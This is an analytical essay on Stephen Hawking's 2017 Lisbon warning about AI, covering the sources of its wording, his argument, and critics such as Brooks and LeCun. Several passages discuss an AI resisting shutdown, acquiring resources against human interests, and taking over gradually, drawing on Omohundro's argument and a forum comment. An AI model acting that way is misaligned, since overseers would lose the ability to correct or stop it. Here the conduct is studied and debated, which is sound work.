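# Stephen Hawking's 2017 Web Summit warning about artificial intelligence

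## What Hawking said in Lisbon and where the words came from

Stephen Hawking addressed the Web Summit in Lisbon by video on the evening of 6 November 2017. He spoke about artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human intelligence. He said that success with AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst, and that nobody knew which. He put a condition on the bad outcome, gave no probability or date for it, and called himself an optimist.

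Hawking was an English theoretical physicist at Cambridge, well known to scientists for his work on black holes and to the public for a best-selling book on cosmology. He had lived with motor neurone disease since he was 22. He died in March 2018, aged 76, four months after the speech.

Web Summit is a large annual technology conference that moved from Dublin to Lisbon in 2016. The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity* reports that attendance grew from fewer than 400 at the first conference in 2010 to almost 60,000 in 2017. It also gives 60,000 as the size of Hawking's audience, but that figure is for the whole conference. According to the organisers' press release, in Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), he spoke to a capacity crowd of 15,000 at the Altice Arena.

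Hawking appeared on the arena's screen rather than travelling to Lisbon. His appearance was unannounced, according to Evolving Science, an online science magazine. Feedzai, a company that sells AI for detecting fraud, had invited him. Its chief executive and co-founder, Nuno Sebastião, introduced him with Paddy Cosgrave, Web Summit's chief executive. Sebastião was promoting a code of ethics under which companies would commit themselves to AI systems that are fair and verifiable and do no harm. Cosgrave described AI much as Hawking did, saying it could be the greatest or the worst thing to happen to society since the industrial revolution, and he called regulation essential.

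### The speech in order

Ingham's *The Rise of Powerful AI Will Be Either the Best*, published in the magazine Factor in the month Hawking died, quotes the speech at much greater length than the news reports from the night he gave it. One of those reports, The National's *Stephen Hawking*, has the central sentences in nearly the same words.

Hawking began by saying he was on record as believing that there is "no real difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. He also said there is no limit to what the human mind can learn and develop. "If my reasoning is correct", he argued, computers can in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He did not say how soon this might happen.

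Hawking then turned to his hopes for AI. He said nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI amplified their minds. Perhaps they could undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to the natural world. They would also "aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty".

In the sentence that most people remember, Hawking then said that the creation of "effective AI" might be the biggest event that civilisation has ever seen, "or the worst. We just don't know." AI might help people infinitely, he said, or ignore and sideline them, or "conceivably" destroy them. It could be the worst event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to prepare for – and avoid – the potential risks". Taken literally, this is a fairly modest claim that the worst outcome is possible if people fail to prepare. Hawking did not say that the failure would make it certain, or that good preparation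 would rule it out.

Hawking first warned of powerful autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack. He added "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and great disruption to the economy, with clever machines that might "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". Last, he said AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours and "could destroy us". With weapons and oppression, the harm comes from people who use AI against other people, while jobs could be lost without anyone intending harm. The AI itself is the adversary only in the last case.

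Hawking recalled that he and some others had called for more research in 2014, and said he was "very glad that someone was listening". He asked for "best practice and effective management" in every area of AI development. He told the audience that they were at the forefront of that development, and suggested that everyone stop for a moment and think about AI's benefit to society as well as its capability. He said that AI systems must do what people want them to do, and that research across disciplines, from economics and law to computer security, could be a way forward. This is a rather thin answer to something that might destroy humanity, and much of it is generic. The most specific proposals in the speech came from a European Parliament report on robots, which he summarised as a call for core values, urgent regulation and a European agency for robotics and AI.

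Near the end, Hawking said "I am an optimist" and that he believed people could create AI "for the good of the world" that could work in harmony with them. (Ingham has only "for the world"; the press release and The National both have the longer phrase.) He said people "simply" needed to know the dangers, identify them, manage AI well and prepare for its consequences far in advance. He ended by pleading for early science education and telling his listeners that they were pioneers on the threshold of "a brave new world".

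### Older versions of the same sentences

Hawking had said most of this before, some of it several times. In a 2014 article that The Independent headed with his name, *Stephen Hawking*, he used the release of the science-fiction film *Transcendence* to argue that people were not taking AI seriously enough. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of MIT. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it might also be the last. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. The article came out in more than one version. Wei, in *We should take Skynet seriously*, quotes the Huffington Post version, in which humanity faces "potentially the best or worst thing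 ever to happen" to it, a phrase Hawking was still using in Lisbon.

In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risks (human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future). The letter has a calmer tone and doesn't call AI the biggest or last event in human history. In a passage quoted in Computerworld's *Stephen Hawking*, the signatories describe the potential benefits as huge and ask for research on how to reap them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". A longer document accompanied the letter and was published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The practical middle of the Lisbon speech comes largely from that document: the shift in focus from AI's capability to its benefit to society, the demand that AI systems "do what we want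 them to do", and the list of disciplines, from which the Lisbon version omits philosophy.

The next text is Hawking's speech of 19 October 2016 at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016). The £10 million research centre brought together Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. The speech is only a few paragraphs long, but it already contains the core of the Lisbon speech. Hawking says that AI could amplify human minds and help undo the damage from industrialisation, and warns that it could also bring autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and machines with a will of their own. The line about being glad that someone was listening is there too.

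Six months later Hawking spoke by video to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing. Shao (2017), in *Day one of GMIC*, dates the appearance to 27 April 2017, and the South China Morning Post (2017) reported it as the conference's opening speech. The Chinese science outlet zhishifenzi (2017) published the full English text, which is much longer than the Lisbon speech and includes a passage on nuclear weapons and a more technical argument about machines that redesign themselves. In Lisbon Hawking reused the three possible fates (helped, ignored, destroyed), the millions of jobs and most of the farewell to the "pioneers". He did not repeat his comment on people who believe that humans can control the pace of technology for a good while yet and that AI will fulfil its promise: "I am not so sure."

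The key sentence changed as follows.

| Text | The good outcome | The bad outcome | The condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014 | "the biggest event in human history" | "it might also be the last" | "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
| Open letter, January 2015, as quoted in Computerworld | "potential benefits are huge" | "potential pitfalls" | No condition; a call for research |
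| Hawking in Cambridge, October 2016 | "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation" | "it could also be the last" | "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
| Beijing speech, April 2017, text from zhishifenzi | The same as in Cambridge | "it could also be the last" | "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
| Lisbon speech, November 2017, text from Ingham | "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation" | "or the worst" | Not in the same sentence; it follows shortly afterwards |

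Hawking had already used the word "worst" in Cambridge and Beijing, where he said that nothing better than powerful AI would ever have happened to humanity, or else nothing worse. In Lisbon he kept that sentence and also changed "last" to "worst" in a separate one.

Replacing "last" with "worst" makes the claim weaker and broader. The last event in a civilisation's history ends it, but the worst only has to be worse than earlier ones, such as the Black Death or the Second World War, and civilisation survived both. A tyranny that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, or a war of autonomous weapons that killed a few hundred million people, could be the worst event without being the last. An earlier change, from "human history" in the 2014 article to "our civilisation", had also loosened the claim. The last event in human history is hard to read as anything but extinction, whereas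 our civilisation could end and leave people alive.

"Worst" also fits Hawking's list of dangers better than "last" does. In Cambridge, he mentioned economic disruption two sentences after his warning about the "last" event, though few people expect unemployment to end civilisation.

Hawking still warned of extinction in Lisbon. In Cambridge and Beijing, his sentence about an AI with a will of its own mentioned only a conflict with ours, but in Lisbon he added that such a will could destroy us. Elsewhere in the Beijing speech, he said that AI might "conceivably" destroy people and that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a phrase missing from Ingham's text of the Lisbon speech. He was more careful about the economy in Lisbon, saying that AI "could" bring it great disruption, where he had said "will" in both earlier speeches.

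The position of the condition also matters. In the older versions, the words about learning to avoid the risks were part of the sentence about the "last" event, so anyone quoting the whole sentence had to include them, but the Lisbon sentence can be quoted in full without them. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*, opened her report for Fortune the next morning with the biggest event, the worst and "We just don't know", and mentioned the need for preparation two paragraphs later.

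### Two passages that went wrong in the copying

Reusing old material is normal for a public speaker, and it doesn't weaken Hawking's warning. But the Lisbon text also repeats two earlier passages that aren't reliable enough to cite as fact.

In one passage of Ingham's text, Hawking says that a concern for society's benefit motivated the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. He then says that until recently this panel had focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", which is odd for a panel with that motive. In the original document, Russell and colleagues wrote that such considerations had motivated the panel, which met in 2008–09, and other projects. They called this work a significant expansion of the field of AI, and it was the field that they said had so far focused largely on purpose-neutral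 techniques. Somebody cut the middle of the passage, so the description of the field now appears to describe the panel. The Beijing text has the same error, so the cut dates from April 2017 at the latest.

In Lisbon, Hawking said that if members of the European Parliament voted in favour, the report would go to the European Commission, which would decide on legislation. They had approved it almost nine months earlier. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution of 16 February 2017, so Hawking's passage about it was already ten weeks out of date when he used it in Beijing. Sources disagree about the vote count. EU Reporter (2017) printed the Parliament's press release, which gives 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The Commission did not have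 to follow the resolution but had to give reasons if it refused. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists a Commission response from the same year.

The stale wording probably comes from the BBC's *MEPs vote on robots' legal status*, a news article of January 2017. The vote was still to come then, as the European Parliament's *Robots*, a press release of 12 January, had announced it for February. The BBC's article ends with the report going to the Commission, which "has three months to decide what legislative steps it will take". The Beijing speech repeats those words exactly, and the Lisbon speech repeats them without the three months. Another mistake in the Beijing speech also suggests that the BBC's article was the source. Hawking cited a lawyer, Lorna Brazell, on whales, gorillas and legal personhood, and attributed her remark to the Parliament's report. It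 actually comes from the BBC's article, which quotes her in the middle of its summary of the report.

Hawking told the Lisbon audience that the report acknowledged the possibility of AI surpassing human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", the closest his speech came to giving a date. *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), which Delvaux put to the Parliament's legal affairs committee as the member in charge of the file, contains that phrase. It adds that, without preparation, this could threaten humanity's control of its own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. The Parliament had changed the passage before Hawking quoted it. In the adopted resolution, that recital has only "in the long-term" and omits the words about survival.

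## The case for the warning

In Lisbon Hawking gave his conclusions and little of the reasoning behind them. He never set out the argument in numbered steps, but it has five:

1. A computer can in principle do whatever a brain does.
2. Machines can therefore match human intelligence and then exceed it.
3. A machine of that kind may have aims that conflict with ours.
4. Nobody knows whether the outcome will be good or bad.
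5. People should therefore start preparing well in advance.

Hawking filled many of the gaps elsewhere, including in his Beijing speech, *霍金最新演讲* (Hawking, 2017). In October 2015 he answered questions about AI on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He also gave an interview to *Wired* shortly before the Lisbon speech. The longest version is *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018). His colleagues and family completed the book after his death, so the wording may not always be his, though much of the chapter repeats things he had said before.

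The first three steps matter only for the last danger on his Lisbon list, an AI with a will of its own. Autonomous weapons, oppression and lost jobs don't require a machine that outsmarts anyone. According to the 2018 chapter, the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". So a reader who thinks machines will never match people can still accept much of the warning.

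### Brains and computers

The first step in Hawking's case is that computers can in principle do what human brains do. He told the Lisbon audience that he believed this, but he didn't argue for it. He argues for it in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, because he sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he thinks evolution implies that no qualitative difference separates an earthworm's brain from a human's.

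The second premise is weak. Evolution works in small steps, but small steps can add up to something new in kind, as they did when wingless animals evolved into flying ones. In the questions after the Beijing speech, Hawking also argued that computers' victories at chess and Go showed there was no essential difference between computers and brains. The victories show only that computers can do two of the things that brains do. His best argument, in the same 2018 chapter, is that no law of physics prevents particles from computing better than those in a human brain do. That is hard to dispute if what the brain does is computation.

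Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician who had worked with Hawking on the physics of black holes, denied this, and Hawking named him in Beijing as a colleague he disagreed with. Penrose made his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He built on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and on an argument that the philosopher J.R. Lucas drew from it in 1961. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains the reasoning in detail.

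A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any such system S that covers a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S could prove G, S would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true. A computer that produces theorems also follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to some such system and can never produce its own G. Yet a person can see that G is true, so according to Lucas and Penrose, the person can do something the computer cannot. Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new G. Penrose went on to conclude that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

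The standard reply is that the theorem shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* traces this reply to Hilary Putnam in 1960. To do better than the computer, a person would have to tell whether any given system is consistent, and it is highly implausible that people always can. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that if the mind is such a system, it may also be too complicated for anyone to write down its G. Lucas answered that people drop their contradictions when they notice them, but this shows only that people try to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that the Gödel arguments fail, and the logician Wesley Wrigley concludes the same about Penrose's in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*.

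The failure of Penrose's objection doesn't prove that Hawking was right, but the warning doesn't depend on the whole first step. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI researcher's reply to an earlier warning from Hawking, adds two objections to Penrose's, that computers have no genuine understanding and no consciousness. Hawking's claim was about what a computer can achieve, though, and a Go program can win without understanding anything. The reply also grants that AI may threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than people, for example if badly designed autonomous weapons escalate a conflict with each other.

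### From matching to exceeding

In Lisbon, Hawking said that computers could match human intelligence and went straight on to say they could exceed it. Only the first claim follows from his initial premise, just as a perfect copy of a pump moves only as much water as the original. He needed another premise to show that computers could exceed human intelligence, and over the years he offered several.

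One argument rests on speed and memory. In the 2018 chapter, Hawking expected computers to overtake human intelligence within the next hundred years if they keep doubling both every eighteen months, in line with Moore's law. This is the nearest he came to a date of his own. Speed would certainly help. Ten doublings take fifteen years and multiply speed by about a thousand, so a program that once thought at a human pace would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. But somebody first has to write a program that thinks as well as a person, and faster chips alone don't produce one.

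Hawking also argued that the human level is no ceiling. A Reddit user asked him whether a creature could ever be more intelligent than its creator. He answered that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. (Einstein's parents did not design him, so this doesn't quite answer the question.)

The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) quotes Hawking's argument in the Wired interview that, since people design computer viruses, someone will design an AI that improves and replicates itself, a "new form of life that outperforms humans". The comparison works well for motive, because a single reckless or malicious programmer is enough. It works less well for ability, because a virus can copy itself easily without becoming any cleverer. Reporters also made his warning sound more certain. Price (2017),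 in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, told Fortune's readers that Hawking thinks robots will one day replace humanity completely, whereas in The Next Web's quotation he fears that AI "may" do so.

Hawking's argument depends mainly on the idea that AI could improve itself. In Beijing he said that AI would "take off on its own" and improve its own design faster and faster, and that machines would supersede humans, who are held back by slow biological evolution. On Reddit he said this would start when an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI. The result could be an "intelligence explosion" and machines that surpass us in intelligence by more than we surpass snails. The 2018 chapter credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965.

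Whether there is an explosion depends on how the gain from each redesign compares with the previous gain. If the first redesign adds 10% to a machine's original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20%. If every redesign multiplies ability by 1.1, fifty of them multiply it by more than a hundred. Hawking assumed something like the second case without giving a reason. The contrast with slow evolution is also a bit unfair to humans, whose abilities have grown mostly through learning and tools. In the 2018 chapter, Hawking himself hoped for implants that connect brains to computers.

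The Next Web treated the second step as settled because all nine members of a 2017 panel in California had said that superintelligence (a machine that far surpasses the most able humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) was likely. The panel included Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, but nine invited speakers are not a representative sample of the field. Tegmark, who agreed with Hawking about most of this, said in an interview published as *Transcript* (Davey, 2017) that the world's leading AI researchers "totally disagree" about when, if ever, superintelligence will arrive.

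### Conflict without malice

Before this warning, a teacher of AI had asked Hawking on Reddit about the "evil AI" of the newspapers. He replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent machine will be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people are in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. He compared people to ants in the way of a hydroelectric project, whose head has nothing against ants but will drown them if their anthill is where the reservoir will be. He had thus already denied that he meant a machine that wakes up and rebels, which is what a "will of its own" makes people think of.

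A biologist then objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that nobody has any reason to expect the same of AI. Hawking agreed that a designed AI can in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's view that a very intelligent AI will probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal is, because both make it more likely to achieve that goal. People whose resources it takes would suffer even if the goal was harmless.

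Hawking's argument about an AI's goals is the strongest part of his case, but it also needs the premise that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI goals that include respecting limits and letting people switch it off. Otherwise, designers could give it those goals. He supplied this premise in Beijing, where he called the existing tools, "such as reinforcement learning, and simple utility functions", inadequate for the control problem, which is how to ensure that a very capable AI system does what people want and can be corrected or stopped. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. Hawking didn't explain what is wrong with them. The usual worry is that a reward or a score captures only what its designers remembered to include, and a capable system may find ways to raise it that they would hate. For example,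 the score for a dam project might leave out the ants living on the land to be flooded.

In the Davey interview, Tegmark divided the problem into getting a machine to learn our goals, adopt them, and keep them as it gets smarter. He compared the way a machine's goals could change to the way children lose interest in Lego as they grow up. People would also have to agree on whose goals the machine should have, and they don't.

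The 2018 chapter ends with the question of why people couldn't just pull the plug. It answers with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug. Omohundro makes the serious argument that a machine that can foresee its own shutdown has a reason to prevent it, since it cannot achieve much once it is off. The argument does not show that the machine would succeed.

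### Not knowing which

The fourth step is the easiest to accept. Hawking applied it when he told Reddit users not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would or wouldn't arrive in their lifetime.

But he was less careful about the possible outcomes. In Lisbon he said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing in humanity's history, though moments earlier he had mentioned a third possibility, that AI might ignore and sideline us. That would be humiliating, and perhaps bad for us in other ways, but being destroyed would be worse. People might also keep control of AI and, as with electricity, get enormous benefits and a steady toll of accidents. On Reddit he had said only that the outcome was "likely" to be the best or the worst, and he should have kept that wording because it leaves room for other outcomes.

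Not knowing which outcome will come also doesn't make them equally probable. Hawking gave no number for any of them.

### Why start early

The last step doesn't require a high probability of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and that spending a total of $500 billion on preparation would remove a tenth of that risk. The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1, or 8 million. That comes to $62,500 per life, which is cheap by the standards of road safety in rich countries. The table varies two of the invented numbers.

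| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk that preparation removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One tenth | 8 million | $62,500 |
| 0.1% | One tenth | 800,000 | $625,000 |
| 1% | One thousandth | 80,000 | $6.25 million |
| 1% | None | 0 | The money is wasted |

People usually argue about the first column, but the second matters just as much. If researchers in 2017 couldn't guess what a dangerous AI would look like, their work might have barely reduced the risk. Preparation could even do harm, such as by delaying cures for diseases or helping someone build the dangerous machine sooner. Hawking said very little about how well preparation would work, beyond expressing faith in good management and research.

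Hawking wrote on Reddit that it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, so researchers should start now rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". In the 2018 chapter, he added that people learned to handle fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but may get only one chance with strong AI. This is a good reason not to wait for the first disaster, if that disaster could be final. His other comparison is less fair. He imagined aliens sending a message that they would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether we would just tell them to call when they got here. The aliens in this example have announced that they are coming, but Hawking had told people not to believe anyone who was sure that strong AI was coming.

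### Support at the conference

Tegmark spoke at the same Web Summit and backed Hawking on the main point. According to Forrester's *Web Summit 2017 Points Toward A More Reflective Tech Crowd* (2017), he warned of the risks if AI-driven machines have goals that conflict with human ones, and if the wealth AI generates is not shared fairly. Stafford's *Web Summit 2017* (2017) reports that Tegmark compared managing AI to launching a rocket: "You need to know how to steer it too." The comparison fits the third and fifth steps because a rocket's steering has to be built in before launch.

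Hawking had made the point about wealth on Reddit. He wrote that if machines produce everything, everyone can live in luxury or most people can end up miserably poor, depending on whether the owners of the machines block redistribution. He thought the trend was towards widespread poverty.

Tegmark's agreement counts for less than a stranger's would, because he was president of the Future of Life Institute and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. They also shared material. In the Davey interview, Tegmark used the fire extinguisher example and the idea of a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it, more than a year before both ideas appeared in Hawking's posthumous book.

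Cosgrave and Sebastião supported a different part of the warning. In the press release that Startup Reporter published, Cosgrave asked for "agreed ethical practices" alongside regulation, arguing that AI was already part of daily life, and wondered whether governments and industry were prepared. Sebastião said he wanted AI to be "ethical and controllable" and proposed his code of ethics as the way to achieve this. Neither mentioned machines that outsmart people. A company could follow the code by building a fraud detector that is fair to bank customers and whose decisions auditors can check, without getting any closer to controlling a superintelligence.

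## The replies from optimists and critics

Several speakers at Web Summit were more optimistic about AI than Hawking, but none seems to have been answering him directly. Verdict's *From the Influencers*, a page of quotations in a technology magazine, puts his sentence about the biggest or worst event in civilisation's history next to remarks by three of these speakers and a robot. The remarks look like replies mainly because they appear on the same page as his. Commentators in the press did write about Hawking by name. AI researchers had mostly made their objections before the Lisbon speech, and they were usually objecting to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who told American state governors in July 2017 that AI threatened the existence of civilisation.

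### At the conference

Brian Krzanich, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, disagreed with Cosgrave about regulation. He said it was too early to regulate AI because it was only beginning and needed room to grow, and he asked, "What would you regulate around artificial intelligence today?" Nobody in 2017 could have written a safety standard for superintelligence, because nobody knew how to build it, so the question is fair in that case. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, because a government can forbid an army to let software choose its targets even if the government doesn't know how the software works.

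Jim Adler, managing director of Toyota AI Ventures, said that technological disruption always creates more jobs than there were before, in places people don't expect. This doesn't contradict Hawking, who had said that machines might swiftly destroy millions of jobs. If AI removed 10 million jobs in five years and created 12 million over the next twenty, there would eventually be more jobs than before, as Adler said, but only after the rapid losses Hawking warned about.

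Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, attended as "security ambassador" for the antivirus company Avast. He said that intelligent machines would not make people obsolete "but complacence might", which is close to Hawking's view that the outcome depends on what people do. *Kasparov talks to Sophia the Robot* (2017), a notice on his website, describes him as optimistic about technology that leaves room for human ingenuity, morality and guidance. In an interview with Business Insider (2017) at the conference, he said he preached collaboration with machines because "in the games environment humans were doomed". This is an odd basis for optimism, because collaboration makes sense while people are still better at something, and Hawking worried about machines that are better at everything.

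Stafford reports that Bryan Johnson, whose company Kernel develops tools to read and write the brain's signals, believed humans are a far greater threat than AI. But two of the dangers Hawking listed, weapons and oppression, come from humans who have AI, so the two threats are hard to separate. Johnson's remedy was to improve people, and he expected that within 15 to 20 years tools would perfect memory and let people converse with AI.

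The day after Hawking's speech, Ben Goertzel, chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, appeared in the same arena with two of the company's robots. One looked like Albert Einstein, and the other, Sophia, had an expressive rubber face and had just received Saudi citizenship. According to The Portugal News, Sophia's lines included a promise that robots would not destroy the world but would take people's jobs. Verdict's version adds that this would be a good thing because "Working is a drag anyway". Einstein's lines were gloomier and included a warning that robots would be able to take on human values, "and this is going to be a problem".

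Sophia was a much simpler machine than it looked. Goertzel told Quartz that the company ran it in three ways:

- As a research platform, it could answer simple questions, such as whether a door was open.
- As a reciter, it spoke text that staff had loaded beforehand, while software matched its expressions and pauses to the words.
- As a chatbot, it chose among pre-written responses according to what a person had said and to information from the internet, such as cryptocurrency prices.

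Duke's *Sophia the robot*, an account of the show, reports that Goertzel said at a press conference that the software on stage used a simple decision tree, a set of branching rules for picking the next line. Duke likens the robot to an old answering machine. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards describes asking it some unplanned questions in Lisbon. When he asked about *Blade Runner*, it sensibly checked whether he meant the book or the film. But when he asked how it learned things, it replied, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?"

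Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, dismissed Sophia as "Wizard-of-Oz AI". Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* also reports Goertzel's reply that he had never pretended the robot was close to human intelligence. But David Hanson, who founded the company, had agreed on American television that it was "basically alive". Sophia's promise not to destroy the world and its line from a 2016 demonstration, "OK, I will destroy humans!", are both worthless as evidence about AI.

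### In the press

In *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization*, London accurately told TechRadar's readers that Hawking was describing possibilities, not certainties, and had been as optimistic as he was cautious. London also found the dangers on Hawking's list "far more down-to-earth" than science fiction about enslavement by robots. This is true of the dangers London quoted, but he stopped quoting at the economy and left out the danger of an AI with a will of its own.

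The Next Web published its article on the day of the speech, but it was about the *Wired* interview. Its headline was about AI curing disease "if it doesn't kill us all", though the article admitted that such headlines are often the "fast-food version" of the real conversations. Detrick's headline in Fortune the next morning had the same structure, with the end of poverty in place of the cure for disease. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* had made a similar complaint a couple of years earlier. Responding to coverage of the January 2015 open letter, it objected to "shrill headlines" that kept quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

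The American political blog Hot Air made fun of the speech with a headline that AI will destroy us all "unless it turns out to be great". Its writer asked whether to stock up on canned goods and ammunition or buy leashes for a herd of unicorns. But the writer shared some of the alarm and imagined hackers making every self-driving car accelerate and swerve left at rush hour.

Slashdot's *Hawking* (2017), a thread with 243 comments on a technology forum, opens with an anonymous comment headed "Fear mongering", which argued that AI was far too primitive to be an existential threat and that companies building profiles of everyone were a greater worry. Another commenter wrote that computers cannot think and that Hawking "doesn't know what he's talking about". Someone replied that a program can be dangerous without meeting anybody's definition of AI. Another compared the discussion to one about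 superweapons in 1920, when people had no particular reason to expect nuclear weapons within 30 years. One comment described AI taking over without a revolt, as people hand it trading, then economic policy, then military strategy, because those who have already done so are winning.

One commenter told others not to listen to a cosmologist about AI, and cited Penrose as a great mind who had written nonsense outside his field. This is a reasonable argument against trusting Hawking just because he was famous. But Penrose's book argued that computers cannot do what brains do, so if the book is nonsense, it no longer counts as an objection to Hawking's warning.

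### Could the warning ever be wrong?

Hot Air's joke contains the serious objection that Hawking's forecast fits every outcome. He said AI might turn out well or badly, which gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

The objection applies to the widely quoted sentence, "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation. Or the worst," but not to the whole speech, because Hawking added that AI could be the worst event unless people learn to prepare for the risks and avoid them. Hot Air misreported this as a claim that everyone will die unless scientists *don't* focus on ethics. With that condition, Hawking made two claims that could be false. He claimed that a catastrophe is possible, which would be false if machines can never become that powerful and people can never do that much harm with weaker ones. He also implied that preparation can help, which would be false if nothing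 anyone does affects the result. A warning that allows for both outcomes can still be useful, as when a surgeon tells a smoker that an operation could cure him or kill him, and that he should give up cigarettes first.

It is very hard to judge a warning like this by what happens later. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe without preparation at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%. If nobody prepares and all goes well, the first person had given that result a probability of 90% and the second 99.99%, so an observer who had thought them equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only 53% to 47%. If people do prepare and all goes well, the two will disagree about whether the preparation was necessary. Hawking gave no figure, so nobody can do this calculation for his warning. Critics therefore have to examine the reasoning behind it, as Rodney Brooks had done at length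 two months before the speech.

### Rodney Brooks's case

Brooks is a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016) introduces an interview in which he explained why Hawking and Musk were wrong to fear the future of robots. In July 2017, responding to Musk, he told an audience at MIT that the people giving these warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", while those who do know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. In Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the reporter, not Brooks, included Hawking among the people giving the warnings. That September, Brooks (2017) published his full case on his website in a long essay about such predictions in general.

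The remark about who works in AI is true of Hawking but not of some who agreed with him, such as Stuart Russell. In his own essay, Brooks also blames researchers for the worry about machines with the wrong goals. He thought they had found an interesting problem and used their prominence to promote it as urgent. The difficulty of making products is better evidence of how long advanced AI will take than of what it will do when it arrives.

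Brooks's argument about performance and competence is much better. He says that people see a machine perform one task and credit it with the broad competence of a human who can do that task. We can assume that a person who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same label without being able to answer either question. Brooks made the same point about Go, and it directly undermines Hawking's argument from chess and Go. A good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016, could not.

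Brooks also attacked "exponentialism", the assumption that whatever has been doubling will keep doubling. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have given the iPod about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The growth stopped because customers could already fit all their music on the device. Moore's law was failing because the parts of a chip were approaching physical limits. He argued that progress in AI had never followed such a law. The recent success of deep learning, the technique behind most of the advances of the 2010s, had taken thirty years and surprised everyone. These points count against both Hawking's forecast from Moore's law and his idea of an intelligence explosion.

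Brooks thought deployment would be slow too. Factories still relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one major manufacturer told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. A German team had driven an autonomous van 20 kilometres along a public motorway in 1987, and thirty years later self-driving cars were still not in general use. But these examples involve hardware, and Brooks himself pointed out that Facebook could release new features almost hourly because deploying new code costs next to nothing. Slow adoption in factories would protect factory workers' jobs for a while, but it wouldn't delay an AI that does its damage over the internet.

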